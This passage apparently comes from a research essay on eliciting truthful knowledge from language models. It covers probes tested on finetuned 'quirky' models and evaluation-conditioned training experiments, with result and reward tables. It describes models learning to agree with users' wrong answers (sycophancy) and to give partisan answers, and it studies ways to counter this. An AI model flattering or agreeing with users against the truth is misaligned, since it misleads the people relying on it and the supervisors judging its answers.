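Such a probe is trained on questions that people can check and on cases where the model's output follows the truth, but it must also work on harder questions and in cases where the output doesn't follow the truth. Prompting a base model can test only whether the probe works on harder questions. Testing the other case requires a model whose outputs stop following the truth, which quirky models provide.

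Suppose researchers finetune a model to add correctly for Ann but to leave out the carried digit for Ben, so its answer to 17 + 25 is 42 for Ann and 32 for Ben. They train a probe on Ann's easier sums and then apply it to Ben's harder ones. A probe that had learned only to predict the model's output would mark 32 as correct for Ben. If the probe marks 42 instead, the model must still contain information about the correct sum that its output doesn't show.

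This is useful evidence for latent knowledge, and it matters for weak-to-strong training, where a student may learn to give its supervisor's wrong answers without losing the right ones. However, most people would also answer 42. Ben's mistake follows a rule the researchers invented, so the test can distinguish truth from the model's output but not from common opinion. Sturgeon and colleagues' role-playing models have the same limitation, because most modern text also rejects what the historical figures believed.

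The test would be more informative about common opinion if the wrong context called for popular misconceptions. Even then, if the probe were trained on uncontroversial facts, a direction for truth and a direction for what people say would fit the training data equally well. The probe's answers about the misconceptions would show which direction it had learned. But a correct answer could still come from the feature for careful writers if such writers had already corrected the misconception.

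### Asking for a better evaluator

A different approach is to tell the model during training whose judgement it is learning from. In evaluation-conditioned training, which Harris and colleagues introduced in August 2026, each prompt describes the evaluator who will reward the answer. The evaluators are all imperfect in different ways. When developers use the model, they describe a better evaluator than any in training and hope the model answers to meet that evaluator's standards.

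Harris and colleagues present this as a response to systematic errors. They think a capable student may ignore errors that would complicate an otherwise simple pattern, which is close to the commenter's argument about simplicity. An error that follows its own simple rule, such as approving whatever the user says, is easier to learn. If the prompt states that the evaluator has this weakness, the model can associate the error with that kind of evaluator instead of adopting it everywhere.

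In their first experiment, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on political answers written from four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The training prompts gave the correct viewpoint for one version of the model, no viewpoint for another, and a randomly assigned viewpoint for a third. At test time, the researchers asked for an "unbiased" answer, a description used in none of the training examples. They used 1,350 new pairs of prompts, each pair approaching a topic from opposite political sides.

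| Model | Even-handedness | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| No viewpoint in the prompts | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Random viewpoints | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Correct viewpoints | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The descriptions prevented a little under half of the loss in even-handedness that the biased answers caused. The original model remained the most even-handed, but it also refused most often. The model trained with correct viewpoints had learned to be partisan on request, and probably still had some of the original model's ability to write a balanced answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers, and a related model had written the training answers, so Harris and colleagues take the results to show only the direction of the effect.

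The second experiment used the one-digit additions on which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct tended to agree with the user. The model learned through rewards that depended on the evaluator's suggestibility, s:

| User's answer | Model's verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Incorrect" | 1 |
| Wrong | "Correct" | s |
| Right | "Correct" | The larger of 1 and s |
| Right | "Incorrect" | 0 |

When the user is wrong, a model gets more reward for honesty if the evaluator's suggestibility, s, is below 1, and more for agreement if s is above 1. During training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. If its values were spread evenly, a model that didn't know s would get the same average reward for agreeing with a wrong answer as for being honest about it, so it had no reason to stop agreeing. A model that could read s in the prompt had a reason to be honest with the less suggestible evaluators. The researchers then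 tested this model with s described as zero, a value it had not seen in training.

Accuracy averaged 73.8 percent with correct descriptions, compared with 51.5 percent without descriptions and 48.4 percent with random ones. In six of the nine runs with correct descriptions, the model learned to respond to the description. In the other three, it kept agreeing with the user as it had before training. If those three runs stayed near 50 percent accuracy, the other six averaged about 86 percent.

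The model didn't have to go far beyond its training to pass this test, because half of the training range already rewarded honesty more than agreement, as a strict evaluator would. The experiment therefore shows that a description can bring out knowledge the model wasn't using, but not that a model can infer how to satisfy an evaluator whose standards differ in kind from any it has met. It also doesn't separate truth from common opinion, because the rejected opinion belonged to one user who couldn't add, and nearly everyone else would have given the right sum.

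Applied to weak labels, the method would require supervisors whose mistakes differ in a way that points towards the truth. Imagine three supervisors labelling the same 100 claims, 10 of which involve a misconception that all three share:

| Supervisor | Wrong labels on the other 90 claims | Wrong labels on the 10 misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Least reliable | 36 | 10 |
| More reliable | 27 | 10 |
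| Most reliable | 18 | 10 |

A student that reads each supervisor's reliability in the prompt can learn that more reliable supervisors make fewer mistakes on the 90 ordinary claims. If researchers then ask for a perfect supervisor's labels, the student can continue that trend. But it can't learn from the labels that a better supervisor would reject the 10 misconceptions, because even the most reliable one accepts them all. The student could get those 10 claims right only if it already took "perfect" to mean that the labels would be true, not just that respected people would agree with them.
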